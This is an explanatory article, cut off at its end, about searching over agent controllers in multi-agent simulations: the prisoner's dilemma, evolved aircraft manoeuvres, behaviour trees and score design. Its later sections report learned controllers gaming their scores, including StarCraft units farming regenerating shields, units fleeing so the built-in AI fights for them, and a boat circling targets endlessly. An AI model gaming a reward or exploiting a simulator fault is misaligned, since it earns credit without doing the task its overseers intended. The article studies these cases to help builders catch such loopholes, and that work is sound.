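# Searching over agent controllers to find unexpected strategies in multi-agent simulations

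## What controller search is and why it finds things nobody planned

Controller search is a family of computational methods for deciding how a simulated agent should act. A researcher builds a simulation and decides how to score what happens in it. A program then tests large numbers of candidate rules against other agents and keeps those that score well. The approach is old, and *Emergence and Stability of Self-Evolved Cooperative Strategies using Stochastic Machines* (2020) credits one branch of it, the evolution of small abstract machines, to Fogel in the 1960s. Controller search is known for finding strategies that nobody planned. Some of these are clever, some are useless, and a few win by exploiting or misleading the other agents.

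An agent here is anything in the simulation that observes and acts, such as an aircraft, a robot or a card player. Its controller, often called a policy, is the rule that maps what the agent observes, and any memory it has, to its next action. In a multi-agent simulation, several agents act in the same world, so each controller's results depend on the other controllers. The search ranks controllers by a number called fitness, or score. The population is the set of controllers the search holds at one time.

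Papasimeon and Benke (2021), in *Multi-Agent Simulation for AI Behaviour Discovery in Operations Research*, describe a simple case from Australian defence research in which one simulated aircraft tries to get behind another. At every time step, its controller receives the positions and velocities of both aircraft and returns a command, such as turn left or speed up. The crudest of their three scores is 1 when the pursuer is anywhere behind the target and the target is anywhere in front of the pursuer, and 0 otherwise.

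### A controller small enough to read

Much of the early work used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at once whether to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. (These values are from *Background to Axelrod's Tournament*, in the manual for Axelrod, a software library that runs such games.) Defecting always scores more than cooperating in a single round, yet two defectors do worse than two cooperators. If the same pair plays many rounds, each player can respond to the other's earlier choices, and the best choice is no longer obvious.

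Axelrod (1987), in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describes two computer tournaments he ran for the repeated game. Game theorists submitted 14 programs to the first, and the second received 62 entries. Some were intricate, but the simplest, tit-for-tat, won both tournaments. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

Tit-for-tat is easy to write as a finite state machine, a controller with a fixed number of internal states, an action for each state, and conditions for moving between them. It needs two states. In state A the machine cooperates, and in state B it defects. It starts in A. After each round it goes to A if the opponent cooperated and to B if the opponent defected, whichever state it was in before. Constant defection is simpler still, with one state and one action. Five rounds between the two go like this:

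| Round | Tit-for-tat's state | Tit-for-tat | Constant defection | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | cooperates | defects | 0 and 5 |
| 2 | B | defects | defects | 1 and 1 |
| 3 | B | defects | defects | 1 and 1 |
| 4 | B | defects | defects | 1 and 1 |
| 5 | B | defects | defects | 1 and 1 |
| Total | | | | 4 and 9 |

So tit-for-tat loses, 4 to 9. It can never outscore its opponent in a match. But two copies of tit-for-tat earn 15 points each over five rounds, while two constant defectors earn only 5 each. If each controller plays one match against each type, tit-for-tat totals 19 and constant defection totals 14. A controller's fitness therefore depends on its opponents as well as on the controller itself, and changing the opponents can reverse a ranking.

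Two-state machines are few enough to list. *Games between Programs* (Wolfram, 2026) gives the number of possible machines with s states as (2s²)^s, because each state has two possible actions and s possible destinations for each of the opponent's two moves. That makes 64 machines with two states, some of which behave identically, and about a million with four. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) trained machines with sixteen states, for which the formula gives roughly 2 × 10⁴³. That is too many to list, so people search instead.

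### One generation of an evolutionary search

Evolutionary search is modeled on breeding. Axelrod used it to look for strategies that would do well against the entries in his second tournament, and his set-up is small enough to follow in full.

He first needed controllers that a program could cut up and alter. Each of his controllers chooses its move based on the last three rounds. A round can end in four ways, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible recent histories, and a string of 64 letters, each C or D, gives the move for each history. Six more letters stand for imaginary moves before the game begins, which serve as the history in round one. The whole controller is a string of 70 letters, and there are 2⁷⁰, or about 10²¹, such strings. The search starts with twenty strings filled in at random.

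Each of the twenty controllers then plays 151 moves against each of eight fixed opponents, about 24,000 moves in all. Axelrod chose these eight because results against them very closely predicted results against the whole tournament field. A controller's fitness is its weighted average score over those games.

Selection uses scores to determine which controllers have offspring. A controller with an average score mates once, one that scores a standard deviation above the average mates twice, and one that scores a standard deviation below doesn't mate. Ten matings with two offspring each keep the population at twenty.

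Recombination, or crossover, builds the offspring. If one parent is all Cs and the other all Ds, and both strings are cut after the third letter, one child gets three Cs followed by 67 Ds, and the other gets three Ds followed by 67 Cs. Mutation then flips an average of one letter for every two offspring. The twenty children replace their parents and the scoring starts again. Axelrod did forty search runs of 50 generations each, from different random starts.

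No step in the loop refers to reciprocity or retaliation, yet most runs ended with controllers very similar to tit-for-tat. They defected after the opponent defected, and went back to cooperating once the opponent did.

### Two other ways of proposing controllers

Reinforcement learning also searches for high-scoring controllers, but usually by adjusting one controller instead of selecting from a population. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as learning by repeated trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The controller, often a neural network with many adjustable numbers, acts with some randomness so that it tries variations on its current behaviour. The training program then changes the numbers in small steps to make well-rewarded actions more likely. In an interview quoted in the paper, David Silver, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo, says that training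 a program against itself keeps trying new strategies, adopts whatever works, and accumulates millions of tiny discoveries. Papasimeon and Benke note that their scoring functions can serve as either the reward in reinforcement learning or the fitness in an evolutionary search.

In code rewriting, the controller is a program's source code. A language model receives the current program, perhaps with its match results or its opponents' source code, and writes a new version. The search runs the new version in the simulation and keeps it if it scores better. The model replaces crossover and mutation, but selection works as before. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tests two abilities this requires, predicting the cooperative behaviour of more than 230 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and writing competitive programs. A random string of Cs and Ds contains no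 knowledge of game theory, but a language model's training data very likely included tit-for-tat, so that strategy is less of a discovery when the model produces it.

### Why the results surprise people

Controller search finds unplanned strategies partly because a score specifies a result but leaves the means open. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, imagine an engineer who evolves a robot to clear litter from office floors. The goal is defined by how much litter the robot picks up, but the search works on sensor readings and motor commands. Many combinations of these can achieve the goal, and the engineer chose none of them. In their example, the robot clears 72% of the litter, and the engineer still cannot fully explain how.

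*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) points to a well-known result in theoretical computer science that, for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome just by reading the code, without running it. Other agents make prediction harder still, because a small change in one controller changes what its opponents do next, which changes the situations the controller meets.

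It is harder to say how often this produces a real surprise. Lehman and colleagues present 32 anecdotes, chosen from 90 that researchers in the field submitted in response to a call. These are good evidence that surprises occur in many laboratories, but a poor guide to how often, because uneventful runs do not become anecdotes. Axelrod's 40 runs are more useful here because he reports all of them. Evolution did much better than tit-for-tat in 11 of them, although tit-for-tat had won both tournaments and Axelrod had not thought much improvement was possible. The rules in those 11 runs opened with a defection, which no controller resembling tit-for-tat would do.

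### Four senses of "unexpected"

People use "unexpected" to mean at least four different things, and readers can't easily judge a claim of discovery until they know which meaning is intended.

In the weakest sense, a result is unexpected if the builder did not predict it. Lehman and colleagues define surprise this way, as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and they acknowledge that it describes the experimenter's experience. Surprise in this sense varies between observers and is hard to check afterwards, since people overestimate how predictable a result was once they know it.

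A stronger claim is that the strategy is new to experts in the domain. AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016 is a good candidate. According to Silver, players learn to make that kind of move on the third or fourth line, and AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Dharna and colleagues also describe a case where only the weaker claim holds. Researchers trained agents that took account of how their opponents were learning, and were surprised when the agents arrived at tit-for-tat, which had won Axelrod's tournaments decades earlier. *Creativity in a nutshell* makes the same distinction for human ideas, between those new to the person who has them and those that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had before.

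Behaviour can be unexpected in the sense that an observer sees a pattern that isn't written into any of the designer's local rules. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, make this part of their test for emergence, but they also require that the link between rules and pattern be non-obvious to the observer. They discuss a robot with two built-in behaviours, seeking walls and avoiding obstacles, which together make it follow a wall. Its designer called the wall-following emergent because the robot has no rule for keeping an even distance from the wall. Ronald and colleagues disagree, because anyone who knows the two behaviours can work out the third. It seems better to keep the two criteria separate. Whether the rules include wall-following can be checked directly, and the answer stays the same once the behaviour is no longer surprising. The same is true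 of the tactics that Masek, Lam and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering emergent agent behaviour with evolutionary finite state machines*, evolved for simulated aircraft out of generic actions.

Finally, a strategy may be possible only because of a simulator fault, a feature that the simulation's builders did not intend. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 student tournament in a form of tic-tac-toe played on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by naming a square extremely far away. Its opponents' programs enlarged their boards to include the square, ran out of memory and crashed. A simulator fault differs from a badly chosen score, which rewards the wrong thing even when the simulation works correctly, though Dharna and colleagues admit that the boundary is fuzzy.

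A strategy can surprise a simulation's builder without being new to experts or exploiting a bug. Suppose robots from two firms share the aisles of a simulated warehouse. They can drive, stop, lift and lower, and they are programmed to treat any machine that has stood still for ten seconds as broken down and steer around it. A search returns a controller that parks its robot across the busiest aisle, waits until the rival robots have turned off to take a longer route, and then drives in. The builder never thought of this strategy, and no rule mentions blocking or feigning a breakdown. But any experienced driver knows the trick, so it is not new to experts, and the simulation is working as its builder intended.

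Now suppose a second controller drives its robot through closed gates because the simulator checks for collisions too rarely to detect a fast robot. This is a fault in the simulator, and it wouldn't surprise the builder if they had seen the same bug last year.

### What people use it for

One use of controller search is finding new tactics, and Papasimeon and Benke explain why a defence laboratory would want to do this. Programmers usually build simulated pilots by interviewing experts and coding what they say, so the resulting agents reproduce current practice with existing aircraft. Autonomous aircraft are unlikely to fly the same way, and they have no experienced operators to interview. Papasimeon and Benke use "behaviour discovery" for the search methods that might make up for this missing expertise. The aim is to find behaviour that is new to experts, and they list measuring the novelty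 and robustness of a discovered behaviour as an open problem.

A second use is testing a system for unwanted behaviour. The tester holds the system fixed and searches over the controllers of the agents around it, with a score that rises when the system misbehaves. Simulator faults, which spoil a search for tactics, may be what the tester wants to find. In 1997, a search without opponents exposed such a fault. Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and nearly perfect solutions appeared suspiciously fast. They produced forces so large that the number overflowed and the simulator sometimes recorded zero. Lehman and colleagues report that insights from this experiment informed later work on using evolution to find software bugs.

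The third use is the scientific study of how cooperation and deception arise. In a further experiment, Axelrod dropped the eight fixed opponents and let the population play against itself. Cooperation first declined, because defection scores well against players that do not respond to it. After ten or twenty generations the trend usually reversed, as controllers that returned cooperation began to score well against each other. In *The Coevolution of Automata in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Miller evolved finite state machines under both perfect and imperfect reporting of moves, and found that the difference in information led to significantly different strategies. Deception can be studied in the same way if the word means only that one agent's behaviour leads another to act on a false cue, to the first agent's benefit. By that definition the robot parked across the aisle is deceptive,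 and a researcher can change the ten-second rule, run the search again and see whether the behaviour still evolves.

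## Choosing how the controller is represented

A search over agent controllers can find a strategy, such as parking a robot across a warehouse aisle, only if the controller's format can express it. The choice of format also affects how many candidates there are and whether a person can read the winning controller. The usual formats are fixed action sequences, finite state machines, behaviour trees, neural networks and program code.

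### One trick in five formats

A fixed action sequence represents the warehouse robot's trick as a list of commands: drive to the aisle, stop for 25 seconds, drive in. The robot follows the list whatever its rivals do, so if they take 30 seconds to leave, it drives into them.

A list like this is good enough when the robot always starts in the same place and its rivals always react in the same way. Every encounter then goes the same way, so the best fixed sequence scores as well as the best controller in any other format. A neural network that learns under those conditions may end up as little more than a fixed sequence, and you couldn't tell from its score.

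A finite state machine can carry out this strategy with two states, Block and Enter. In Block, the robot stands still across the aisle, and in Enter, it drives forward. The machine switches from Block to Enter when the sensors no longer detect a rival. The current state acts as a memory, so two robots with identical sensor readings behave differently if one is in Block and the other is in Enter.

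A behaviour tree has conditions and actions at the ends of its branches, and each of these either succeeds or fails. The branches are connected by nodes that control which of them run. A sequence node runs its branches in order until one fails, and a selector node runs its branches in order until one succeeds. For the warehouse trick, the root is a selector with two branches. The first is a sequence containing the condition "a rival is in the aisle" and then the action "stand still", and the second is the action "drive in". While a rival is present, the sequence succeeds and the selector stops there. Once the aisle is empty, the condition fails, so the selector moves on to "drive in".

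The tree and the state machine behave differently if a rival comes back when the robot is halfway down the aisle. The robot with the tree stops, because the tree is checked from the root at every step and the condition is true again. The robot with the state machine keeps driving, because it is in Enter and has no transition back to Block. A designer could get either behaviour from either format, but in each format a search will find one behaviour more easily than the other.

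A neural network multiplies the sensor readings by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple function. It does this in one or more layers, and the last layer produces a number for each possible command. This works well for gradual responses, such as slowing down as a rival gets closer, which a tree or a state machine could only approximate with many separate conditions. But usually no single weight represents a rule like "wait until the aisle is empty", so people have to watch the robot to find out what it does.

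Program code can express all of this, as well as things that are awkward in the other formats, such as counting how often each rival has fallen for the trick. But code is hard to search because most random edits to a program stop it from running, which is one reason people now have language models write the edits.

### How large the search becomes

For the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Wolfram's formula gives 64 state machines with two states, 1,048,576 with four, and about 7 × 10¹⁶ with eight.

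These totals overstate the number of distinct strategies. Of the 64 two-state machines, 32 have the same action in both states, so they always cooperate or always defect. Another eight have different actions in the two states but never leave the starting state, so they also do the same thing every round. The remaining 24 all behave differently, so together with constant cooperation and constant defection there are 26 distinct strategies.

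A large space can also lack a strategy that a small one contains. Each of Axelrod's matches lasted 151 moves, and there are 2¹⁵¹, or about 3 × 10⁴⁵, fixed sequences of that length. None of them is tit-for-tat, because a fixed sequence cannot respond to the opponent's moves, but tit-for-tat is one of the 26 strategies that a finite-state machine can represent with two states.

The number of possible behaviour trees grows even faster. In 2019, Masek, Lam and colleagues evolved trees to control units in a simple strategy game (*Evolving behaviour trees for automated discovery of novel combat strategy*). Each leaf was one of four actions (attack the closest enemy, attack the closest base, move toward the closest ally, or wait) or one of three checks (for enemies, allies or bases). Selectors and sequences, each with one to four branches, connected the leaves. These parts can form 5,607 trees with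 up to two levels, about 2 × 10¹⁵ with up to three, and about 3 × 10⁶¹ with up to four. The study allowed a depth of six. As with the state machines, many of these trees behave identically, for example when they differ only in that one checks the same condition twice in a row.

Counting candidates isn't very informative for neural networks because their weights vary continuously. Papasimeon and Benke describe the relative situation of two aircraft with two angles, the distance between them and the difference in velocity. A network that takes in those four numbers, has one layer of 16 units, and chooses among four commands has 148 adjustable numbers. Searching over them is easier than that count suggests because a small change to one weight usually causes a small change in behaviour, so a training program can work out which direction is an improvement. In a state machine, redirecting one transition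 can change everything that happens afterwards. The difficulty of a search depends at least as much on how gradually behaviour changes as on the number of candidates.

Readability also depends on size. A state machine with two states is easy to follow from a drawing, but one with sixteen states has 32 arrows, and the reader has to trace long paths to see what it does against a given opponent. With a tree, the reader can start from an action and work back through the conditions that led to it, although evolved trees often contain branches that never affect anything. Long programs may also be hard to read. Readability matters in practice because it helps people edit evolved controllers. *A Genetic Programming Framework for 2D Platform AI* (2018) evolves game-character controllers that a designer can then edit without using a programming language.

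### Evolving only the transitions

The simplest way to search for a tactic is to keep its structure and adjust its parameters. *Tactics Exploration Framework based on Genetic Programming* describes earlier military work in which experts built the structure of a tactic and an evolutionary algorithm optimised the critical parameters. Such a search can improve a known manoeuvre but is unlikely to produce a different one. Papasimeon and Benke report that their project began this way, with an existing state machine for getting behind another aircraft. They then deleted the transitions between its states and evolved new ones.

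Masek and colleagues describe this second step in their 2018 study. Two aircraft, blue and red, start within sight of each other and fly toward each other. The evolved controller flies the blue aircraft and has to get behind the red one and follow it. The textbook manoeuvre for this, the stern conversion, begins with a turn away from the opponent.

Each state in the machine is something the aircraft does, such as flying in a particular direction, and the machine can go from any state to any other. The researchers chose the states, and evolution set the conditions for changing between them.

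To test a transition, the controller takes red's position, velocity and acceleration and subtracts blue's. It then rotates these three differences, Δp, Δv and Δa, to match blue's heading. The results describe red as blue's pilot would see it, so the same condition works anywhere on the map. Each difference has an x, a y and a z component, which makes nine numbers. Every transition has its own minimum and maximum for each of the nine, and the controller can take the transition only if

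minimum ≤ component ≤ maximum

for all nine at once. If more than one transition passes the test, the controller picks one of them at random.

Each transition therefore needs 18 constants. A machine with n states has n(n − 1) transitions, so the search has 18n(n − 1) numbers, or genes, to set.

These conditions are fairly crude. Each one describes a box in nine dimensions with sides parallel to the axes, so it can only approximate a rule with a slanted boundary. For example, a pilot might want to turn when red's closing speed exceeds a threshold that rises with distance.

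Masek and colleagues ran the search with two sets of states. In the purpose-built version, they wrote four states by hand to carry out the parts of the stern conversion. In the generic version, they used seven low-level flight actions, such as flying left and up or flying level. The search settings differed as well:

| | Purpose-built states | Generic states |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 4 | 7 |
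| Genes | 216 | 756 |
| Population | 50 | 100 |
| Maximum generations | 300 | 1,000 |
| Chance of mutation for each gene | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Average genes mutated at a time | about 22 | about 0.8 |
| Maximum simulations in one search run | 75,000 | 500,000 |

The last row includes five simulations per candidate. The same controller can fly differently each time because the choice between transitions is random, so its fitness is the average over the five simulations. The researchers repeated each experiment 30 times with different starting populations.

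They used four opponents. One flew in a straight line, and another used pure pursuit, always pointing at the other aircraft. The third, named Shaw after the author of the textbook manoeuvre, flew a hand-optimised stern conversion. The fourth, Evolved Shaw, was a stern conversion machine already evolved against the straight-line opponent.

### What the two sets of states found

With purpose-built states, the search often settled on a solution within 20 generations. Against the straight-line opponent, it rediscovered the stern conversion, putting the four states in the textbook order without being given the usual conditions for switching between them. Against pure pursuit, the controller it found stayed in its own pure pursuit state. Against Shaw, however, the search found a new strategy, which was to wait for the opponent to turn away and then follow it as it passed.

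The generic version started with nothing that resembled a manoeuvre and took many more generations. Against the straight-line opponent, it found an approximation of the stern conversion and scored lower than the purpose-built version. It scored significantly higher against the other three. It pursued the pure pursuit opponent better than the hand-coded pursuit state did, and Masek and colleagues think it had probably discovered lead pursuit, in which the pilot aims ahead of the target. Against Evolved Shaw, it drew the opponent into a turn and then looped around behind it, a tactic the purpose-built version never found.

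Masek and colleagues conclude that complex, problem-specific states bias a search toward known solutions, while simpler states lead to more novel solutions but require more computation. This is plausible because a state that already contains half a manoeuvre is hard to use for anything else, whereas a state like "left and up" can be part of almost any flight path.

But the table shows that the two versions were run with different search settings. The generic version had twice the population, more than three times as many generations and a much lower mutation rate, so some of its advantage may come from a better search. The purpose-built version converged quickly, so extra generations alone probably wouldn't have helped it much. Its higher mutation rate may have mattered more. Genes run from 0 to 1, and a mutation adds a random number with a standard deviation of 1, so most mutations are large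 compared with that range. Making about 22 such changes at once would disrupt most good controllers. Running the purpose-built states again with the generic version's settings would be a useful test.

Masek and colleagues describe the evolved tactics as human-readable, but the study only partly supports this. An analyst can replay a flight and see which state the aircraft was in at each moment. With generic states, though, the replay shows a series of small turns and climbs, and 756 thresholds determine when they happen. An analyst could recognise the loop behind the opponent more easily from the flight path than from the controller. Meaningful state names are part of what makes a state machine readable, but the states that had them also made the search more conventional.

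### Partial credit and greedy pursuit

The score in the 2018 study gave credit for getting part of the way. Once per simulated second, for up to 250 seconds, blue earned one point for each of five conditions that held:

- red was within 30° of blue's nose
- blue was within 30° of red's tail
- the distance between them was between 500 and 3,000 feet
- their altitudes differed by less than 500 feet
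- their speeds differed by less than 100 knots

Partial credit helps at the start of a search, when no candidate can do the whole task. But Masek and colleagues found that it favoured greedy pursuit. An aircraft that points straight at its opponent earns the first point immediately and keeps earning it. The stern conversion gets behind a straight-flying opponent sooner, but it starts by turning away, which gives up that point.

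The faster manoeuvre can score lower, as in this made-up example. Suppose the altitude and speed conditions always hold, so both controllers get at least two points per second. The greedy controller also keeps its nose on the target, which earns a third point per second, and gets into position after 100 seconds. It then earns five points per second for the remaining 150 seconds, so its total is 3 × 100 + 5 × 150 = 1,050. The other controller turns away and points at the target again only as it gets into position, after 80 seconds. Its total is 2 × 80 + 5 × 170 = 1,010. The search would keep the greedy controller even though it took 20 seconds longer to get into position.

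The choice of states made this worse. In the purpose-built version, pure pursuit was a single state, so a machine that started there and stayed there did reasonably well with few or no transitions to get right. The stern conversion needed all four states at the right times. The generic version had no single state that worked well on its own, so the search could not settle on such an easy answer. The same scoring rule can therefore harm the search more with one representation than with another.

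### What one simulator leaves open

All of these results come from one simulator and one kind of encounter, a close-range engagement between two aircraft. Blue's goal was a favourable position, and the score didn't require it to hold that position long enough to launch a weapon. The researchers also evolved and judged the controllers against the same opponents. Waiting for Shaw to turn away works because a stern conversion starts with a turn away, so it might not work against a pilot who opened differently. Evolved Shaw was harder to beat, but it was still fixed and couldn't adapt to blue's new tactic.

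Masek and colleagues present the loop as an example flight, so we know that the search can find it but not how many of the 30 repeats did. The loop is new compared with the stern conversion and with what the purpose-built states produced, but we don't know whether it would be new to a fighter pilot. The paper mentions earlier work by Smith and colleagues in which test pilots evaluated and approved the evolved manoeuvres, and a similar check would have helped here.

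The group kept using state machines for a while. In *A simheuristic approach for evolving agent behaviour* (2019), Lam, Masek and colleagues again evolved the transitions between states rather than the states themselves, and provided workable starting settings for others to use in their own searches.

### Moving to behaviour trees

After the state machines, the project moved to behaviour trees, which let evolution change a controller's structure as well as its thresholds. Papasimeon and Benke describe two stages, one that evolved tactics using complex trees and a library of conditions and behaviours, and one that generated new trees by genetic programming. Genetic programming is evolutionary search over tree structures, in which crossover swaps a branch of one tree for a branch of another and mutation replaces a branch with a random new one.

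Behaviour trees are convenient for evolutionary search because every branch is a small working controller, so swapping branches between two trees produces another valid tree. State machines are harder to recombine because a state copied from one machine into another brings transitions that pointed to states in the old machine. According to *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2020), several studies have evolved trees that outperform manual designs.

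Masek, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *A genetic programming framework for novel behaviour discovery in air combat scenarios*, applied the method to beyond-visual-range combat, where the aircraft are too far apart for the pilots to see each other. Distinct strategies emerged when the simulation included the effects of electronic warfare. This is good evidence that evolved trees respond to changes in the simulated world. We can't tell from it whether trees are better than state machines at finding new tactics, because the 2018 experiments used a different kind of combat.

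An evolved tree may also only match what experts can already do. *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees* (2024) reports five trials of a 200-generation search. The researchers put a simple baseline tree into every generation and gave it preference in crossover and mutation. The best evolved tree scored −19.45, the same as a tree that an expert had built by hand. Matching an expert's score is useful when no expert is available, but it isn't evidence of a new strategy.

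How the controller reads the tree also matters. A conventional tree is read from the root every time, so the controller has no memory and can act only on what it observes. It can't easily behave one way early in a battle and another way later. In an extension of the strategy-game work, Masek's group compared this with two alternatives in a scenario where one heavy unit and one ranged unit faced five light ones. In the first, evolution could insert "pause" nodes, and the next reading continued from the last pause. In the second, the controller ran one node per reading and continued from there at the next.

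The group did twelve search runs with each method and looked at the best controller from each run. With conventional reading, all twelve lost. With pause nodes, eight won and four lost. With one node at a time, eight won and four drew. Both alternatives keep the controller's place in the tree between readings, and this simple memory probably explains most of the difference. The comparison covered only one scenario, but all three methods used the same conditions and actions, so a researcher who had tried only conventional trees might have wrongly concluded that those conditions and actions were too simple to win with.

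A richer format doesn't help much if there isn't time to search it. In the 2019 strategy-game study, Masek and colleagues used populations of 100. On a small map, a run of 20,000 generations played about two million games in around seven hours. On a larger map representing urban warfare, about a million games took about 200 hours, nearly 60 times as long per game. Both runs could test only a tiny fraction of the possible trees. The researchers had to cap the number of generations, and they note that longer runs might have found better solutions.

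One response is to split the problem into levels. In Papasimeon and Benke's simulator, a search can treat whole behaviours, such as pure pursuit, as single actions, so it only has to work out when to use them. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates the control of individual units from a commander's mission planning, because the two tasks need different algorithms and training. This makes the search more manageable, but the 2018 results suggest a drawback, since every ready-made behaviour includes some of its designer's ideas about how to fight. Papasimeon and Benke still consider the right level of abstraction an open problem. They also report that writing a score that worked was difficult in all of their evolutionary work, whatever the controller's format.

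## Writing the score and catching loopholes in the simulation

A score has to be highest for the behaviour the builder wants. It also has to separate bad controllers from slightly better ones early in the search, when none is close to the goal. These requirements often conflict, which is probably part of why Papasimeon and Benke found scores so hard to write.

A sparse score gives points only when a controller reaches the goal. Early on, every candidate may score zero, so selection can't rank them and the search is little better than guessing until one succeeds by luck. A shaped score avoids this by giving partial credit for intermediate steps, but the builder has to guess which steps matter, and a controller may get this credit without ever reaching the goal.

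### Three scores for the same manoeuvre

Papasimeon and Benke wrote three scores for ACE0, their aircraft simulator. All three use two angles. The aspect angle is 0° when the pursuer is directly behind the target and 180° when the pursuer is directly in front. The nose angle, which they call the antenna train angle, is 0° when the pursuer points directly at the target and 180° when it points directly away from the target.

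The Offensive Quadrant score is 1 if both angles are 90° or less, and 0 otherwise. The Shaw score comes from the conditions for firing a weapon from behind. It is 1 only if the aspect angle is at most 60°, the nose angle is at most 30°, the distance is within the weapon's limits and the difference in speed is small enough. The McGrew score varies continuously. For an aspect angle A and a nose angle N, in degrees, it is

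½ × [(1 − A/180) + (1 − N/180)] × e^(−|R − R_d| / πk)

where R is the distance between the aircraft, R_d is the distance the pursuer should keep, and k controls how quickly the score drops as R moves away from R_d. At exactly the desired distance, the last factor is 1.

Suppose the pursuer is at that distance and meets the Shaw score's range and speed limits. Three positions then score as follows:

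| Aspect angle | Nose angle | Offensive Quadrant | McGrew | Shaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 20° | 1 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 80° | 20° | 1 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 180° | 0° | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

For the top row, the McGrew calculation is ½ × (0.75 + 0.89) = 0.82.

When a pursuer improves its aspect angle from 80° to 70°, its McGrew score rises from 0.72 to 0.75, but its Shaw and Offensive Quadrant scores stay the same. The Shaw score can't reward a smaller aspect angle until a controller reaches 60°. If two aircraft had random positions and headings on a flat map, the pursuer would meet the Shaw score's angle conditions only one time in 18, and it would still need the right distance and speed. It would meet the Offensive Quadrant conditions one time in four, but that score stops rewarding improvement once the pursuer is roughly behind the target.

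The McGrew score has a different weakness. It counts a degree of nose angle the same as a degree of aspect angle, though turning the nose is much quicker than flying around behind the target. In the last row of the table, the two aircraft are flying straight at each other, and the pursuer still gets half the maximum score for pointing at its target. This kind of partial credit favoured greedy pursuit in the evolved state machines.

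Small mistakes in a formula can also matter a lot. Papasimeon and Benke measure both angles from −180° to 180°, but their printed McGrew formula has no absolute-value signs. A program that followed it literally would give nearly 2 points to a pursuer with both angles at −179°, where the target is right behind it, and only 1 point for the perfect position. The simulator's own code presumably handles this, since Papasimeon and Benke write that the score peaks when both angles are zero. But if someone copied the printed formula, a search would quickly find the positions that score nearly 2 points, even though the person might not notice the problem.

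Papasimeon and Benke also use the scores to compare methods, and note that different approaches do well on different measures. Searching with the McGrew score and then checking the winners with the Shaw score could therefore be an easy safeguard.

### Shields that grow back

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles from the video game StarCraft II. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) explains that each unit on the learning side has its own controller, which observes only what is near that unit. The game's built-in AI usually commands the enemy.

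Researchers have scored these battles in at least three ways. The first two columns below follow *FoX* (2023), leaving out some minor components, and the last follows *Credit Assignment and Efficient Exploration based on Influence Scope* (2025).

| Event | Shaped | Partly sparse | Win or loss only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | Plus for damage dealt, minus for damage taken | None | None |
| Enemy unit dies | +10 | +10 | None |
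| Own unit dies | −5 | −5 | None |
| Win | +200 | +200 | +1 |
| Loss, or time runs out | None | None | −1 |

*Credit Assignment and Efficient Exploration based on Influence Scope* reports that standard learning methods fail to learn when the score reflects only a win or a loss. Even FoX, which had done well with the partly sparse score, struggled. These results make a strong case for shaping the score in this setting.

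But the shaped score had a loophole. Units of the Protoss race have shields as well as health, and the shields regenerate after a period out of combat, as *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. The challenge's designers rewarded damage to either. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the controllers stopped killing Protoss enemies when they had the chance and instead repeatedly let the shields recover and depleted them again.

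In a made-up example, the last surviving enemy has 100 points of health and 50 of shield. Killing it at once earns 150 for the damage, 10 for the kill and 200 for the win, or 360 in total. Shooting down the shield and letting it recover earns 50 each time, so six cycles followed by a kill earn 660. Eight cycles earn 400, which is more than a quick win earns, even if time runs out before the controllers win.

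The designers patched the exploit. One simple way to close such a loop is to subtract a point for every point of health the enemy regains, so that a full cycle of damage and recovery earns 50 − 50 = 0. Damage still earns points on the way to a kill, so the score still guides the search early on.

Before running any search, a builder can check for this problem by listing every event that earns points and asking whether it can repeat. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players get points for hitting targets along the course. Dharna and colleagues recount how a controller trained on those points found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20% more than human players on average, without finishing the race.

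If a controller scores above the supposed maximum during the search, something is wrong with the score, the simulation or the builder's arithmetic. For example, according to *Shapley Machine* (2025), the StarCraft score is scaled so that the highest achievable total in any battle is 20. If a builder calculates that maximum from the enemies' starting health and shields, a controller can exceed it by repeatedly damaging shields as they regenerate.

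### Leaving the battlefield

Sparse scores avoid the shield problem but don't protect against simulator faults. Jakob Foerster, who also worked on the StarCraft challenge, told Dharna and colleagues about the first experiments without shaping. The scores were rising, and the team thought the controllers were learning to fight. When they looked at the behaviour, they found that the units had learned to run out of the area where the training program controlled them. Outside it, StarCraft's built-in AI took over and played fairly competently.

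The score was reasonable here, and the units really were doing better, but the learned controllers had found a way to make the built-in AI do the fighting. The designers changed the boundary logic so that the built-in AI could no longer take over.

They could instead have subtracted points for leaving the area, but this would have been a weaker repair. The handover would still have been possible, and a controller might have accepted a small penalty for a likely win. Dharna and colleagues give a similar rule of thumb, to change the reward when the score is at fault and the simulation when the environment is.

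### Hide-and-seek

The best-documented case of agents exploiting loopholes in a simulation is a game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained one to three hiders against one to three seekers in a simulated arena with two ramps, three to nine boxes, and randomly placed walls. Agents can move, grab a nearby object or lock it in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

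Each game lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers can't move and nobody scores. After that, each hider gets 1 point per step if every hider is out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. Nobody gets points for touching a box or a ramp.

The controllers trained by self-play, against one another, and the two teams went through six stages:

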